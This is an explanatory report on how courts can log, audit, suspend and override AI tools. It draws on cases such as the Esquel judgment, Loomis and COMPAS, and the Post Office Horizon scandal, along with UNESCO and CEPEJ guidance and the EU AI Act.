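# How courts can audit, suspend and override their AI tools: logs, contract rights, expertise and freedom to depart

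## What a court needs before it can check, stop or depart from an AI tool

Courts use artificial intelligence (AI) to transcribe hearings, translate documents, find precedents, draft orders and score defendants for risk. Here, a court AI tool means any such software that a court or judge uses in handling cases, and its output is whatever it returns, such as a draft, summary, score or warning. Adoption is uneven. In October 2025, the European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ), a Council of Europe body, asked 43 member states whether their courts used generative AI. Of the 33 that answered, 46% said yes, according to CEPEJ's *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025). *From Process to Evidence* (2026) cites a recent survey in which more than 60% of the 112 US federal judges who responded reported using at least one AI tool, and 30% used AI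 for legal research.

Rules on these tools usually leave the decision with the judge. For judges to have that control in practice, a court needs a record of what the tool did, people who are entitled and able to examine it, a way to switch it off without closing the court, and judges who lose nothing by disagreeing with it.

Three kinds of tool come up repeatedly. A risk score rates a person with a number or category, for example on how likely a defendant is to miss a court date. A similar-case search ranks earlier judgments by their similarity to the current case, and some versions warn a judge whose draft departs from them. A drafting assistant writes text, usually with a large language model, a program that generates language from patterns in a large body of writing. Some of these tools' errors are easier to spot than others. Anyone who checks the precedents cited in a draft can find a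 false one, but a wrong score looks like any other score, and a search doesn't show the judgments it missed.

Each of these tools involves several parties. The judge signs the decision, and the court administration buys and runs the software. In many countries, a judicial council governs judges' careers and discipline. The supplier is the company that contracts with the court. Its product may use an AI model from another company, the model supplier, with which the court may have no contract. The litigants usually see only the signed decision.

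### A stray line in Esquel

On 4 June 2025 a criminal judge in Esquel, in the Argentine province of Chubut, sentenced a man to two years and six months in prison for robbery. The defence appealed over camera footage, an expert's comparison of images and the sentence, but did not raise the use of AI. The three appeal judges found a leftover line just above the part of the judgment that dealt with the objections to the evidence. Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel's *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (2025) quotes the line, which in English reads "Here is point IV re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste".

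The line proves little more than that the judge used a chatbot. "Re-edited" could mean that the judge had written the section and wanted it tidied, or that the judge had asked the chatbot to rule on the objections and then asked for a second version. Nobody could tell from the judgment alone what the judge had pasted in, whether it included the defendant's name, or which citations had dropped out.

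The appeal chamber annulled the conviction of its own motion and ordered a new trial. It held that no one could verify how the judgment's reasoning had come about, even though the judgment might look reasoned. On 13 March 2026 the province's highest court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, overturned that ruling in *Provincia del Chubut c/ Payalef, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja* and sent the appeal back to a differently composed chamber. Its reasons, discussed below, bear on who may inspect a judge's use of AI.

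### What an audit log has to contain

An audit log is an automatic, time-stamped record of what went into a tool, which version ran, what came out and what the user did with it. Suppose a judge edits and signs an AI-drafted order, and on appeal a party shows that one of the precedents it cites does not exist. The model may have invented the case, or it may have come from a lawyer's brief that the clerk gave the tool as background. The clerk may have added it while editing, or garbled a correct reference. A citation checker might even have flagged it before somebody approved the order anyway. The signed order looks the same in each case, but a log can help show what happened, and so whether the remedy should be a software repair, a sanction for the lawyer or a change in how chambers work.

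| Log field | What it holds | What nobody can establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| User | The account behind each request | Who asked for the draft, and whether that person had authority to |
| Time | Date and hour of each request, edit and approval | Whether the draft existed before the evidence or argument was complete |
| Documents supplied | Briefs, exhibits and templates given to the tool | Whether the false precedent came from a party's filing; whether sealed material went in |
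| Prompt | The full instruction | Whether the user wanted a summary, a polish or a decision |
| Model version | Model, settings and supplier's configuration | Which other orders may carry the same fault |
| Sources retrieved | The documents and passages the tool found | Whether the model invented a case or misread a real one |
| Output | The text as the tool returned it | Whether the error was in the draft or came later |
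| Edits | Every change between draft and order | Whether a person introduced the error or left it standing |
| Approval | Who approved which text, and when | Whether a judge reviewed the version that the court issued |

Some of these fields have already mattered in real cases. In Colombia, before the oral proceedings in a sexual-offences trial had ended, the defence team found a draft conviction in the digital file, with an assessment of the evidence and an 18-year sentence. The text showed signs of AI use. The Supreme Court upheld the defendant's claim to due process and an impartial trial, as El Cronista's *Corte Suprema pone freno a una escandalosa sentencia hecha con inteligencia artificial* reports. The draft's timing was central to the complaint, because the same text would have raised much less suspicion if it had first appeared after closing arguments.

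Two US federal judges, Henry Wingate in Mississippi and Julien Neals in New Jersey, withdrew opinions after litigants pointed out errors, according to ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) quotes Wingate's explanation that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search service, to pull together information from the docket, and that the draft went out before the usual rounds of review, which include cite-checking tools. His account became public through a letter to Senator Charles Grassley, who had questioned both judges. An approval record would have let the court itself establish which draft went out and who had read it.

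The version field has to record more than a product name, because a supplier can alter a hidden instruction or a search index without renaming anything. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) calls for records of who changed which configuration, on which model version, with which approvals and for which client. The log also has to keep the output itself, because an investigator can't rely on running the prompt again to reproduce it. A language model may give different answers to the same request, and suppliers retire old versions.

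*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), a checklist for hiring software under the European Union's AI Act, includes further questions about log quality: whether the logs hold full content or only metadata, whether they cover calls to outside components, whether the system would detect a changed or deleted entry, and who may read the entries. Courts have reason to ask the same questions, and the Act also imposes logging duties on some court tools. A log that holds only metadata can show that a clerk queried the model at 10:14 without explaining the false precedent.

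Tampering is a concern because the supplier may be keeping the record of its own product's failure. One common protection gives each entry a cryptographic fingerprint that depends on the entry before it, so a later alteration breaks the sequence. *AuditWeave* (2026) proposes a tamper-evident ledger that lets a reviewer trace a conclusion back, in order, through the evidence beneath it. It also identifies that current practice is weak at linking an output to the particular inputs that produced it. In the example of the false precedent, the appellant is asking about that link.

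Even a full log has limits. If a judge signs an unedited draft two minutes after opening it, the log is grounds for suspicion but doesn't show what the judge thought. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) recommends also storing the model's intermediate reasoning steps. These may help an investigator, but the reasoning a model writes out does not necessarily match the computation that produced its answer.

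### Four powers, and what each rests on

A log lets a court see what an AI tool did in a given case. The system must be designed to keep logs before the court starts using it, since nobody can recover a prompt that was never stored. The log may show that the model had the right sources and still produced a false case, but the court would need an investigation to find out why that happened and how often it does.

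To investigate an AI tool, a court needs a contractual right to audit it and staff who can do the audit. The contract has to let the court inspect the tool, its records and its documentation, with the supplier's cooperation. Fortune (2024) reported that a UNESCO draft recommended that developers agree to work with outside auditors commissioned by the court. On staffing, *From Process to Evidence* points out that the committee behind the New York state courts' AI policy consists of judges, administrators, practising lawyers and academics who serve intermittently alongside their regular duties. The courts' technology division approves tools, but its approval means only that a product is technologically safe to use, not that it suits a particular task or is legally accurate.

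Missing documentation also hurts litigants. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) discusses a standard under which US courts would ask whether a government agency had properly scrutinised and documented its AI, without deciding whether the AI-assisted reasoning was correct. Challengers could win by identifying specific flaws, such as bias that the agency's evaluations had missed, but not by merely claiming that AI is untrustworthy. If courts held themselves to that standard, a party challenging a court's AI tool would need to examine documents that the court may never have obtained from its supplier.

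Suspension means taking a tool out of use, for one type of case or entirely, while someone investigates a fault. It requires a contractual right to stop using the tool and a tested manual procedure to fall back on. A court that has cut clerks because drafting became faster may have the right to suspend the tool but no practical way to do so. The court also needs a log to tell which past orders to re-examine and when it is safe to switch the tool back on. If a court can investigate a fault but cannot suspend the tool, the error will keep entering new orders even after the investigation has reported it.

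The last power, override, belongs to the individual judge, who may reject, change or ignore an output. It rests mostly on working conditions, because a judge can have the formal right to depart and still pay for using it. The penalties come in several kinds:

- Discipline: the judge faces proceedings for departing from the output. (The Esquel judge did come under disciplinary scrutiny, as the AI Incident Database records, but for using a tool and not for rejecting one.)
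- Appraisal: the court counts departures against the judge, or counts finished cases, of which a judge who redrafts will have fewer.
- Workload: accepting takes one click, while rejecting takes a written justification, a second signature or an order drafted from a blank page. Nobody need have intended this as a penalty.
- Public blame: a judge who releases a defendant against a high score answers alone if that defendant commits a new crime. A colleague who followed a low score can point to the software.

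Override also relies on the other three powers. A judge who cannot see which sources the tool retrieved has little basis for deciding when to depart from it, and is more prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. If the judge does catch a false precedent, that corrects one order, but the tool will keep giving the precedent to colleagues until somebody investigates.

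But the records that help a court check a tool can also discourage judges from overriding it. The edits field, which shows how a wrong citation got into an order, also records every time a judge disagreed with the tool. If whoever appraises judges can see that field, judges could be penalized for overriding the tool, which they must be free to do without penalty.

### Who may look, and at what

Judicial independence restricts a court's choice of who audits its AI tools and what they can read, whereas a company can usually choose its own auditor and open the files. Someone who reads a judge's prompts and drafts may learn which way the judge is leaning before judgment. The state is often a party to the case, and its ministry may run the courts' computers. Even questions after the event can be delicate, as in Grassley's inquiry, where a legislator asked judges to account for particular orders.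 Both judges answered, one attributing the errors to an intern and the other to a law clerk. Grassley replied that this "ultimately doesn't matter" in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*.

The Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut set much tighter limits on what can be examined. It held that a judge's deliberation is secret, so a judge need not list the materials that went into it or account for those used and discarded. The court pointed out that the province's procedural code protects judges from undue interference by other members of the judiciary or by other branches of government. An appeal court may therefore examine the reasons in the judgment, but not the tools that helped produce them. The province's AI rules, the court's *Directivas para el uso ético y responsable de inteligencia artificial generativa* (2025),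 still bind judges as a duty of office and require human control, critical review and protection of sensitive data. A breach voids a judgment only if it substantially affects a constitutional guarantee or does a party concrete harm.

*Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* takes nearly the opposite position. It proposes that the prompt, the retrieved documents and the outputs form a discoverable record, open to opposing parties and appeal courts, and that judges tell the parties when an AI draft influenced a judgment.

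The Chubut court has the better argument when the problem is a single false precedent, because the appeal judges can see that the case does not exist and correct the order without knowing where the citation came from. The argument is weaker when the harm is not visible in the text. If a judge gave a chatbot the witness statements and asked who was lying, the judgment might read well, and the defendant would have to prove harm from a process nobody had to record. Appeal judges also review only the judgments that someone appeals, so a court administration that wants to know whether the same invented precedent appears in forty other orders needs the log, whether or not the parties may see it.

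Logs also raise a confidentiality problem, because a log with full content is a second copy of everything that went into the tool, which may include sealed exhibits, children's names and a judge's tentative view of a witness. Keeping only metadata protects this material but removes the content needed to explain an output. Dividing access seems more promising. The parties could learn that the judge used a tool and which sources it retrieved, while an auditor appointed by the judiciary reads the full entries with names replaced, and nobody involved in performance appraisal sees the edits. Courts would still need rules for appeals in which the prompt itself is at issue.

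### What UNESCO and CEPEJ ask for

Two international bodies issued guidelines on these matters in December 2025. Neither text is binding.

UNESCO, the United Nations organisation for education, science and culture, based its case partly on a survey. At the end of 2023 it questioned its own global network of judges, court staff, prosecutors, lawyers and legal researchers, and 563 people from 96 countries replied. *Use of AI tools in the Colombian Judiciary* (Gutiérrez and Peralta, 2025) reports that 44% had used AI tools at work, half of those only monthly or once. Gutiérrez also prepared the first draft of UNESCO's guidelines. The *Draft Guidelines for the Use of AI Systems in Courts and Tribunals* (UNESCO, 2024) reports that only 9% said their organisation had issued guidelines or provided AI training. It also reports that 93% were familiar with AI, but only 72% described themselves as moderately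 familiar or better. The results cannot be generalised to judges worldwide because the respondents came from one organisation's network, and their answers are now almost three years old.

UNESCO launched its final guidelines, which contain 15 principles, on 4 December 2025, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals* (2025). In the consultation draft, which had 13, UNESCO asked judiciaries to keep a tool's processes and results traceable and to make sure that auditors could examine it during and after deployment. The final version also includes auditability, along with a clear allocation of responsibility and recommendations that run from procurement to continuing evaluation, according to CADE Project's *UNESCO issues global guidelines on the use of artificial intelligence in courts*. UNESCO also rules out letting automated systems exert decisive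 influence over decisions, and recommends that judicial authorities periodically assess how their members use AI, according to the law firm Marval's *UNESCO Sets Guidelines for AI Use in Courts*. Such assessments may be useful, but they examine judges as well as software, which raises the problem of judicial independence.

CEPEJ gives more detail on auditability. It asks for full traceability, which it explains, citing an international standard, as detailed logs of inputs, model decisions, errors and user interactions. It says courts should have independent technical audits and a right to verify algorithms and training data. It also says courts should use only interpretable models, whose internal decision-making is visible. No widely used large language model clearly meets that condition, so a court that took it literally could hardly use the drafting tools that the rest of the document plans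 for.

CEPEJ says infrastructure should be under public control. Where a court runs open-source models on public servers, judicial or governmental bodies should have exclusive control, but for commercial models CEPEJ accepts collaboration with the supplier. The document is inconsistent about which public bodies should have control. One passage reserves judicial data to the judicial authorities, while the summary gives control to whichever public authority provides the judiciary's IT, which could be a ministry. CEPEJ also lists subjects for the contract, including liability, security audits, incident response, a ban on retraining models with court data without express authorisation, and the destruction of data after a set period. If that period is shorter than the time for an appeal, the supplier could delete data before a party asks for it to support an appeal.

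To keep the adoption of AI reversible, CEPEJ wants courts to begin with administrative tasks and pilots, and to define rollback protocols before they move to advanced drafting and research functions. It says courts should be able to change provider without losing functionality, and to return to earlier systems if generative AI does not objectively improve the service. These measures mainly provide for the planned withdrawal of a tool that falls short of expectations. CEPEJ leaves each judiciary to decide who may order an immediate stop when a tool turns out to be faulty.

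CEPEJ's strongest provisions are on override. It says that outputs must never bind judges and that their use must not be mandatory. Judges may opt out of receiving suggestions and need not specifically justify a departure, which removes one of the most common sources of extra work. Designers should not aim for maximum persuasiveness. CEPEJ warns against direct and indirect pressure in general terms but does not discuss appraisal or public blame. It also says that judges should not have to do anything to activate the system, because procedural law should determine its use in advance. This fits poorly with the other provisions, because judges who would prefer to work without the tool have to make the effort to avoid it if it starts by itself.

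Such guidelines become binding when a national body turns them into rules. Paraguay's Supreme Court has done this with UNESCO's support, adopting a regulation that limits AI to a supporting role and requires disclosure when AI influences judicial processes, according to Digital Watch's *Paraguay introduces AI rules for courts with UNESCO support*.

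## Supplier control of the evidence: the COMPAS risk score and the Horizon accounting system

CEPEJ wants courts to have a right to verify the algorithms they use. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), neither the judge nor the defence had that right, because the supplier of a risk score treated its method as a trade secret. The defendant raised the problem before the Supreme Court of Wisconsin, which let judges go on using the score as long as written warnings came with it.

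### How the score reached the sentence

Prosecutors in La Crosse County said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, and charged him with five offences. Loomis denied any part in the shooting. He pleaded guilty to two of the less severe charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The prosecution dropped the other three, but under the plea agreement the judge could still weigh them at sentencing.

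The judge ordered a presentence report, which gives the court background on a defendant, and it came with a COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) assessment. The company Northpointe designed COMPAS to help corrections departments place, supervise and treat offenders. It uses the defendant's criminal file and an interview. Its risk section shows three bars, each on a scale of one to ten, for the risk of reoffending before trial, reoffending generally and reoffending violently. Loomis was rated high risk on all three.

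A high COMPAS score means that the defendant resembles a group of people who reoffend often, but it doesn't give the probability that this defendant will reoffend. The Wisconsin Department of Corrections acknowledges in its staff guidance that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failed supervision will score medium or high for violence even if they have never committed a violent offence.

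Loomis's presentence report included a warning that risk scores should not determine how severe a sentence is or whether an offender goes to prison. The prosecutor nevertheless told the judge that the scores were factors in choosing the sentence. The judge ruled out probation because the crime was serious and because Loomis's history, including his record under supervision, and the risk assessment suggested that he was "extremely high risk to re-offend". Loomis received two consecutive sentences totalling six years of confinement and five of supervision. The maximum was seventeen and a half years.

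### Why the due process argument failed

Due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, gives a defendant the right to be sentenced on accurate information. Northpointe does not disclose how COMPAS weighs its factors or calculates a score, so Loomis argued that he could not check whether his was accurate. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that the judge did not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

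Loomis relied on two earlier cases about secret reports. In *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), a judge had imposed a death sentence partly because of a report that the defence never saw, and the US Supreme Court held that this denied the defendant due process. A Wisconsin appeal court later applied the same reasoning to lesser sentences. The Wisconsin Supreme Court thought the comparison was imperfect, because Loomis and his judge had the same copy of the assessment. It listed 21 questions with their answers, including twelve arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole. Loomis could check those answers against his record and argue that other facts showed the score was wrong.

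This deals with the inputs but not the calculation. If the form had wrongly listed twelve arrests instead of eleven, Loomis could have corrected the number, but he would not have known whether the correction lowered his score.

Secrecy also hindered Loomis's objection to the use of gender. He believed COMPAS counted being male as a risk factor. The state said COMPAS assessed men and women in the same way and then compared each person with others of the same sex. The justices decided that taking gender into account made the scores more accurate, and that Loomis had not proved that the judge relied on gender. They did not establish which description of the software was correct.

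Finally, Loomis argued that a score about groups had deprived him of an individual sentence. The justices agreed that this would be a problem if the score had decided the outcome. But the trial judge later said that the sentence would have been the same without it, and Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS. The court upheld the sentence unanimously. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack added that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it, a distinction she thought the main opinion had blurred.

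### What a written caution can do

The court barred judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. The score also cannot be the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge has to explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Every presentence report with a COMPAS assessment must list these limits, along with five cautions:

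- The supplier has withheld how COMPAS weighs factors and determines scores, on the ground that the tool is proprietary.
- The scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.
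- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections departments and not for sentencing.

A judge can act on the last of these by giving the score little weight. The others are harder to apply. If a Black defendant scores eight out of ten, the caution about minority offenders gives the judge a reason to doubt the score, but no way to tell whether a fairer one would be seven, five or still eight. Someone with access to the method and the data behind it could at least try to work that out.

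Loomis's own case is also poor evidence that judges and prosecutors will follow a warning. The presentence report already said that the scores were not meant for deciding whether to send someone to prison, yet the prosecutor urged the judge to use them in setting the sentence, and the judge cited them when ruling out probation. The Supreme Court treated the printed warning as proof that the judge knew the scores' limits, and accepted his later statement that the score had made no difference, which nobody could test. Judges may not know how much a score influenced them. The bail studies discussed below examine how judges respond to risk scores in practice.

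Cautions have some value. Defence lawyers can use them to decide what to challenge, and a court can revise them easily. The justices expected to change them, and said a Wisconsin validation study would be a reason to remove or rewrite the caution about the national sample. Justice Shirley Abrahamson would also have required judges to evaluate the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record in each case.

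Abrahamson also described how little her own court had understood about COMPAS. At the hearing, the justices repeatedly asked both sides how it worked and got few answers. Northpointe had asked to file a brief on the tool's history and accuracy, but the court refused over her dissent. The brief might not have revealed any weights, but without it the court set conditions for COMPAS without hearing from the company that knew how it worked.

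### What outsiders could find out without the method

Researchers can measure how often a risk score was wrong, and about whom, without seeing its weights, as long as they have the scores of enough people and know what those people did afterwards. The Wisconsin justices cited several such studies. Those studies are now at least ten years old and come from different states, and the justices noted that COMPAS kept changing.

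The news organisation ProPublica published the best-known analysis two months before the ruling. Using data on 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, its reporters found that Black defendants were far more likely than white defendants to be wrongly rated as higher risk by COMPAS. White defendants were more likely to receive a low rating and then reoffend. Northpointe disputed the analysis.

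Disputes like this can persist even when both sides use the same data, because there is more than one way to count errors. In an invented example, two groups have 1,000 people each, and 500 people in group A and 300 in group B will reoffend. A tool flags 600 people in group A as high risk, of whom 360 reoffend, and 300 in group B, of whom 180 reoffend. A flag is right 60% of the time in both groups, so the supplier can say that a high score means the same thing for everyone. But the tool also flags 48% of the people in group A who don't reoffend (240 of 500) and 17% of those in group B (120 of 700), which a critic can fairly call unequal treatment. When groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool generally can't equalise both measures, and opening the source code would not settle which one a court should care about.

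Studies of overall accuracy also reached different conclusions. A 2012 study for New York State found that the recidivism scale worked effectively, with an accuracy of 71%. In California, a 2007 review found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending by the state's prisoners, or that different evaluators would rate the same person consistently. California's own study in 2010 concluded that the tool was reliable, though not perfect. The general scale reached 0.70, the conventional standard, but the violence scale did not. Such figures usually measure how often a randomly chosen person who reoffended has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. A value of 0.70 means that this happens 70% of the time, while guessing would give 50%.

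Abrahamson cited a 2014 study by Zhang and colleagues in which a model using only four facts about a person (gender, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests) predicted arrests as well as COMPAS did. If that holds generally, a court could replace the secret formula with a short one that is just as accurate and that any defendant could check.

A court can decide from studies of outcomes whether to use a tool at all, but those studies don't show whether a particular defendant's score is right. Access to the method helps the defendant check his score, although it leaves other questions unanswered.

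| Question | The assessment in the file | Scores and outcomes for many people | Inspection of the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the answers about this defendant correct? | Yes, if the defendant checks them | No | No |
| Would correcting one answer change the score? | No | Only roughly | Yes |
| How does gender enter the calculation? | No | Only by inference | Yes |
| Did the software calculate this score as designed? | No | No | Yes |
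| Does the score predict well in this state? | No | Yes | No |
| Which group bears more of the errors? | No | Yes | Only with data on outcomes |

Supporters and critics of the tool reported the ruling very differently. ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016) reported that COMPAS scores would need warning labels. *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, published by Northpointe under its current name, equivant, announced that the court had affirmed the use of COMPAS in sentencing. Both accounts are accurate. Northpointe kept the state as a customer and did not have to reveal how the tool worked, while the state had to print the warnings.

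### Trade secrets and inspection under seal

Suppliers have a reasonable commercial argument for secrecy. Choosing and weighing the factors in a scoring tool may take years, and a rival who saw the result could copy it quickly. Suppliers can also argue that testing is a better guide to whether software works than reading its code.

However, a court can order the supplier to show its method to a named defence expert under a protective order, which forbids the expert to pass it on and sets penalties for doing so. The defence can then look for faults while the supplier keeps its secret from competitors.

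The Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey took this course in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021). Prosecutors wanted to use DNA evidence from TrueAllele, a program that calculates how strongly a DNA sample points to a particular person. The defence asked for the source code so that an independent expert could examine it before the admissibility hearing. Cybergenetics, which makes TrueAllele, objected that the code was a trade secret, and the trial judge refused the request. The appeal court reversed that decision. According to LexBlog, it held that without the code a defendant's right to present a complete defence "may be substantially compromised", and sent the case back for the trial court to compel disclosure under a protective order.

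Criminal Legal News reports that the judges wanted such an order to have "teeth", and listed suspension of a professional licence, disciplinary action and criminal contempt among the possible sanctions. MDMC's *New Jersey Appellate Division Compels Discovery of Source Code* points out a local precedent from 2008, when New Jersey's highest court required the maker of a breathalyser to let a defendant charged with drunken driving review its code. Courts in other states had protected TrueAllele's code, but the New Jersey judges called those rulings a "house of cards" because later courts had relied on an observation in one early case without examining it.

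A filing to the Supreme Court of New Jersey, which Cybergenetics hosts on its website, argues that the appeal judges disregarded many validation studies and peer-reviewed articles and wrongly dismissed other states' decisions. STRmix (2021), which makes competing software, complained that some of the briefs in favour of disclosure made incorrect statements about its product. The point about validation is the strongest of these objections, but Forensic Magazine's *Corey Pickett Case Puts New Jersey Courts and TrueAllele Head-to-Head* quotes the court as saying that "software is not immune from error". A good validation study can show that a program is accurate on the kinds of sample the researchers tried, but it may miss a fault that only an unusual sample triggers, and the defendant needs to know about the sample in his own case.

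Pickett could ask for the code because the prosecution had to show that its evidence was reliable enough to admit. Loomis argued that COMPAS would fail the usual test for expert evidence, but the Wisconsin justices declined to consider this because the rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing. The justices did not discuss confidential inspection in their opinion, and Loomis argued that no judge should ever consider a COMPAS score when passing sentence. A court that adopts a tool for its own use is closer to the Wisconsin case, since nobody offers the tool's output as evidence and no hearing is held on its reliability. The right to inspect then has to come from legislation or from the purchase contract. European model clauses for such contracts are discussed below.

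Under a protective order, each defendant needs an expert who can read the code, and someone has to pay for that expert. An expert who finds a fault may be unable to warn other defendants unless the order allows it. An auditor who works for the judiciary could examine the tool once and report to every court that uses it.

### Horizon: the supplier's word in place of an investigation

Horizon was an accounting system from Fujitsu that the British Post Office used in its branches. It was neither AI nor a court's own tool, but criminal courts convicted people based on its output while Fujitsu and the Post Office controlled most of the evidence that could have shown the output to be wrong.

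The Post Office held subpostmasters, who ran its branches, responsible for any shortfall in their accounts. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office often prosecuted them itself. Between 1999 and 2015, courts reportedly convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting on Horizon evidence, according to Mayer Brown (2025).

A subpostmaster who blamed the software needed the audit data (the stored record of what the system had processed) and information about known faults. Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* cites evidence to the public inquiry that the Post Office knew of bugs a subpostmaster could not have noticed at the counter and did not disclose them to the people it prosecuted.

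The case of Mrs Stubbs, one of the claimants who later sued the Post Office, shows how much depended on the supplier, Fujitsu. She said the Post Office promised a full investigation after her member of parliament intervened, but neither of them ever received any results. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Group Litigation* reproduces the judge's finding that, on the material at trial, the investigation consisted only of Fujitsu asserting that there was "nothing wrong with the kit". He did not consider this an investigation in any normal sense of the word.

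Contract terms affect whether anyone looks at the audit data. If a supplier charges for each extraction, or allows only a certain number each year, a prosecutor saves money by not asking. The defendant has no contract with the supplier and has to get the record through the prosecutor or a court order. A court that buys an AI tool on similar terms would have the same reason as the prosecutor to accept the supplier's assurance instead of requesting the data.

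It took a civil claim by 555 subpostmasters, *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd* (2019), to test Horizon properly. In the High Court, Mr Justice Fraser heard expert evidence from both sides on whether bugs could cause discrepancies in branch accounts, considered the audit data separately, and ruled for the subpostmasters. In their review of the judgment, *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation*, the barristers Green, Donnelly and colleagues (2020) report that he found numerous problems with the system. A subpostmaster alone in a criminal court had no comparable means of proving such problems. Parliament quashed the remaining convictions in May 2024. By 30 September 2026 the redress schemes had paid about £1.73 billion to more than 14,000 claimants, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters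 affected by Post Office scandals*.

### The English presumption that computers work

English law made it even harder for subpostmasters to defend themselves. Criminal courts presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sets out. To rebut the presumption, a defendant needs evidence of a fault, and in the Horizon cases the prosecutor and its supplier held that evidence.

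Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 used to require anyone who relied on computer evidence to show that nobody had used the computer improperly and that it had been operating properly at all relevant times, or that any faults had not affected the output. Parliament repealed the section in 1999 on the recommendation of the Law Commission, which advises on law reform. The Post Office had argued for the change, and the repeal took effect in 2000, the year the Horizon prosecutions began, as Solicitors Journal notes.

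According to the journal, Paul Marshall blames the repeal on the mistaken beliefs that a computer's operator can see most of its errors and that the operator's own input causes most of them. Horizon contradicted the first belief, and people who held the second would naturally suspect the subpostmaster. The journal also mentions revelations that HM Courts and Tribunals Service had covered up a bug in its own software that caused evidence to be lost, overwritten or seemingly lost.

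Restoring section 69 would have helped the subpostmasters, but it would do less for someone in Loomis's position. Horizon malfunctioned, whereas a risk score can be wrong about a person even when the software works as designed, because it deals in probabilities. The *Probable Futures submission in response to call for evidence* makes a similar point about AI in criminal justice, and calls both the old section and the present presumption outdated. Proof that such a tool was working gives a court little reason to believe its output. The court also needs error rates and some idea of how the tool performs on people like the defendant.

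Reform has been slow. The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence in January 2025, and Mayer Brown described the ministry's proposals as keeping the presumption but changing it. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would have restored section 69, as Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records. The legal reform charity JUSTICE backed the amendment, partly because of concerns about AI and deepfakes.

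When the House of Lords returned to the subject on 10 March, peers who had met the minister expected the government to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases. One of them complained that this would leave in place "the absurdity that computer evidence is held to be reliable". Baroness Kidron asked how someone harmed by a glitch could make a case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence (Parallel Parliament). The bill became law on 8 May 2026 (UK Parliament, 2026). Procedural rules could address Kidron's concern without changing the presumption that computer evidence is reliable, if they required prosecutors to disclose fault records and audit data before trial and at their own expense.

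## The European Union: legal duties on logs and suspension, and model contract clauses

English law leaves defendants to find evidence of a computer fault, whereas the European Union (EU) puts more of the burden on suppliers and courts. Its *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires companies that sell certain court tools to build in logs and a way to stop the tool. Courts that use these tools must keep the logs and suspend any tool that puts people's rights at risk.

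None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026 an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Until then, a court's access to records and right to audit depend on national law and on its contracts.

The Act divides duties between providers and deployers. The provider develops an AI system, or has another company develop it, and markets it under its own name. For a court tool, this is normally the supplier. The deployer is whoever uses the system under its own authority, normally the court or the administration that runs it. A court that builds its own tool is both its provider and its deployer.

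### Which court tools are high-risk

The duties on logs and suspension cover only high-risk systems, which Annex III of the Act lists by purpose. Point 8 includes systems that help a judicial authority to research and interpret facts and law, and to apply the law to a concrete set of facts. A drafting assistant that reads the parties' briefs and suggests whether a claim is out of time is covered. Recital 61, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, excludes "purely ancillary administrative activities" that do not affect the administration of justice in individual cases. Its examples, which DATUREX (2024) reproduces, include communication between staff and anonymisation, so a program that removes names from judgments before publication falls outside point 8.

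Article 6(3) exempts some tools that do fit point 8, provided they pose no significant risk to people's rights, for instance because they do not materially influence the decision. The tool must also do one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
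- prepare for an assessment that somebody else will make.

The Esquel judgment shows how hard this boundary is to apply. A chatbot used only to tidy the judge's own text was improving completed work, but one used to rule on the objections was doing what point 8 describes. One product can do both, and the Act classifies a product by the purpose its provider intends. A company that markets its product as a writing aid may therefore escape the duties even if some judges use it to decide cases.

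Software that warns judges when a draft departs from earlier judgments is another difficult case. It is meant to make the judge think again, so it plainly has some influence. But the supplier could argue that the judge reviews each warning, as the exemption requires.

A risk score such as COMPAS could not qualify for the exemption, because a system that profiles people always remains high-risk. The Act also bans risk scores that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime.

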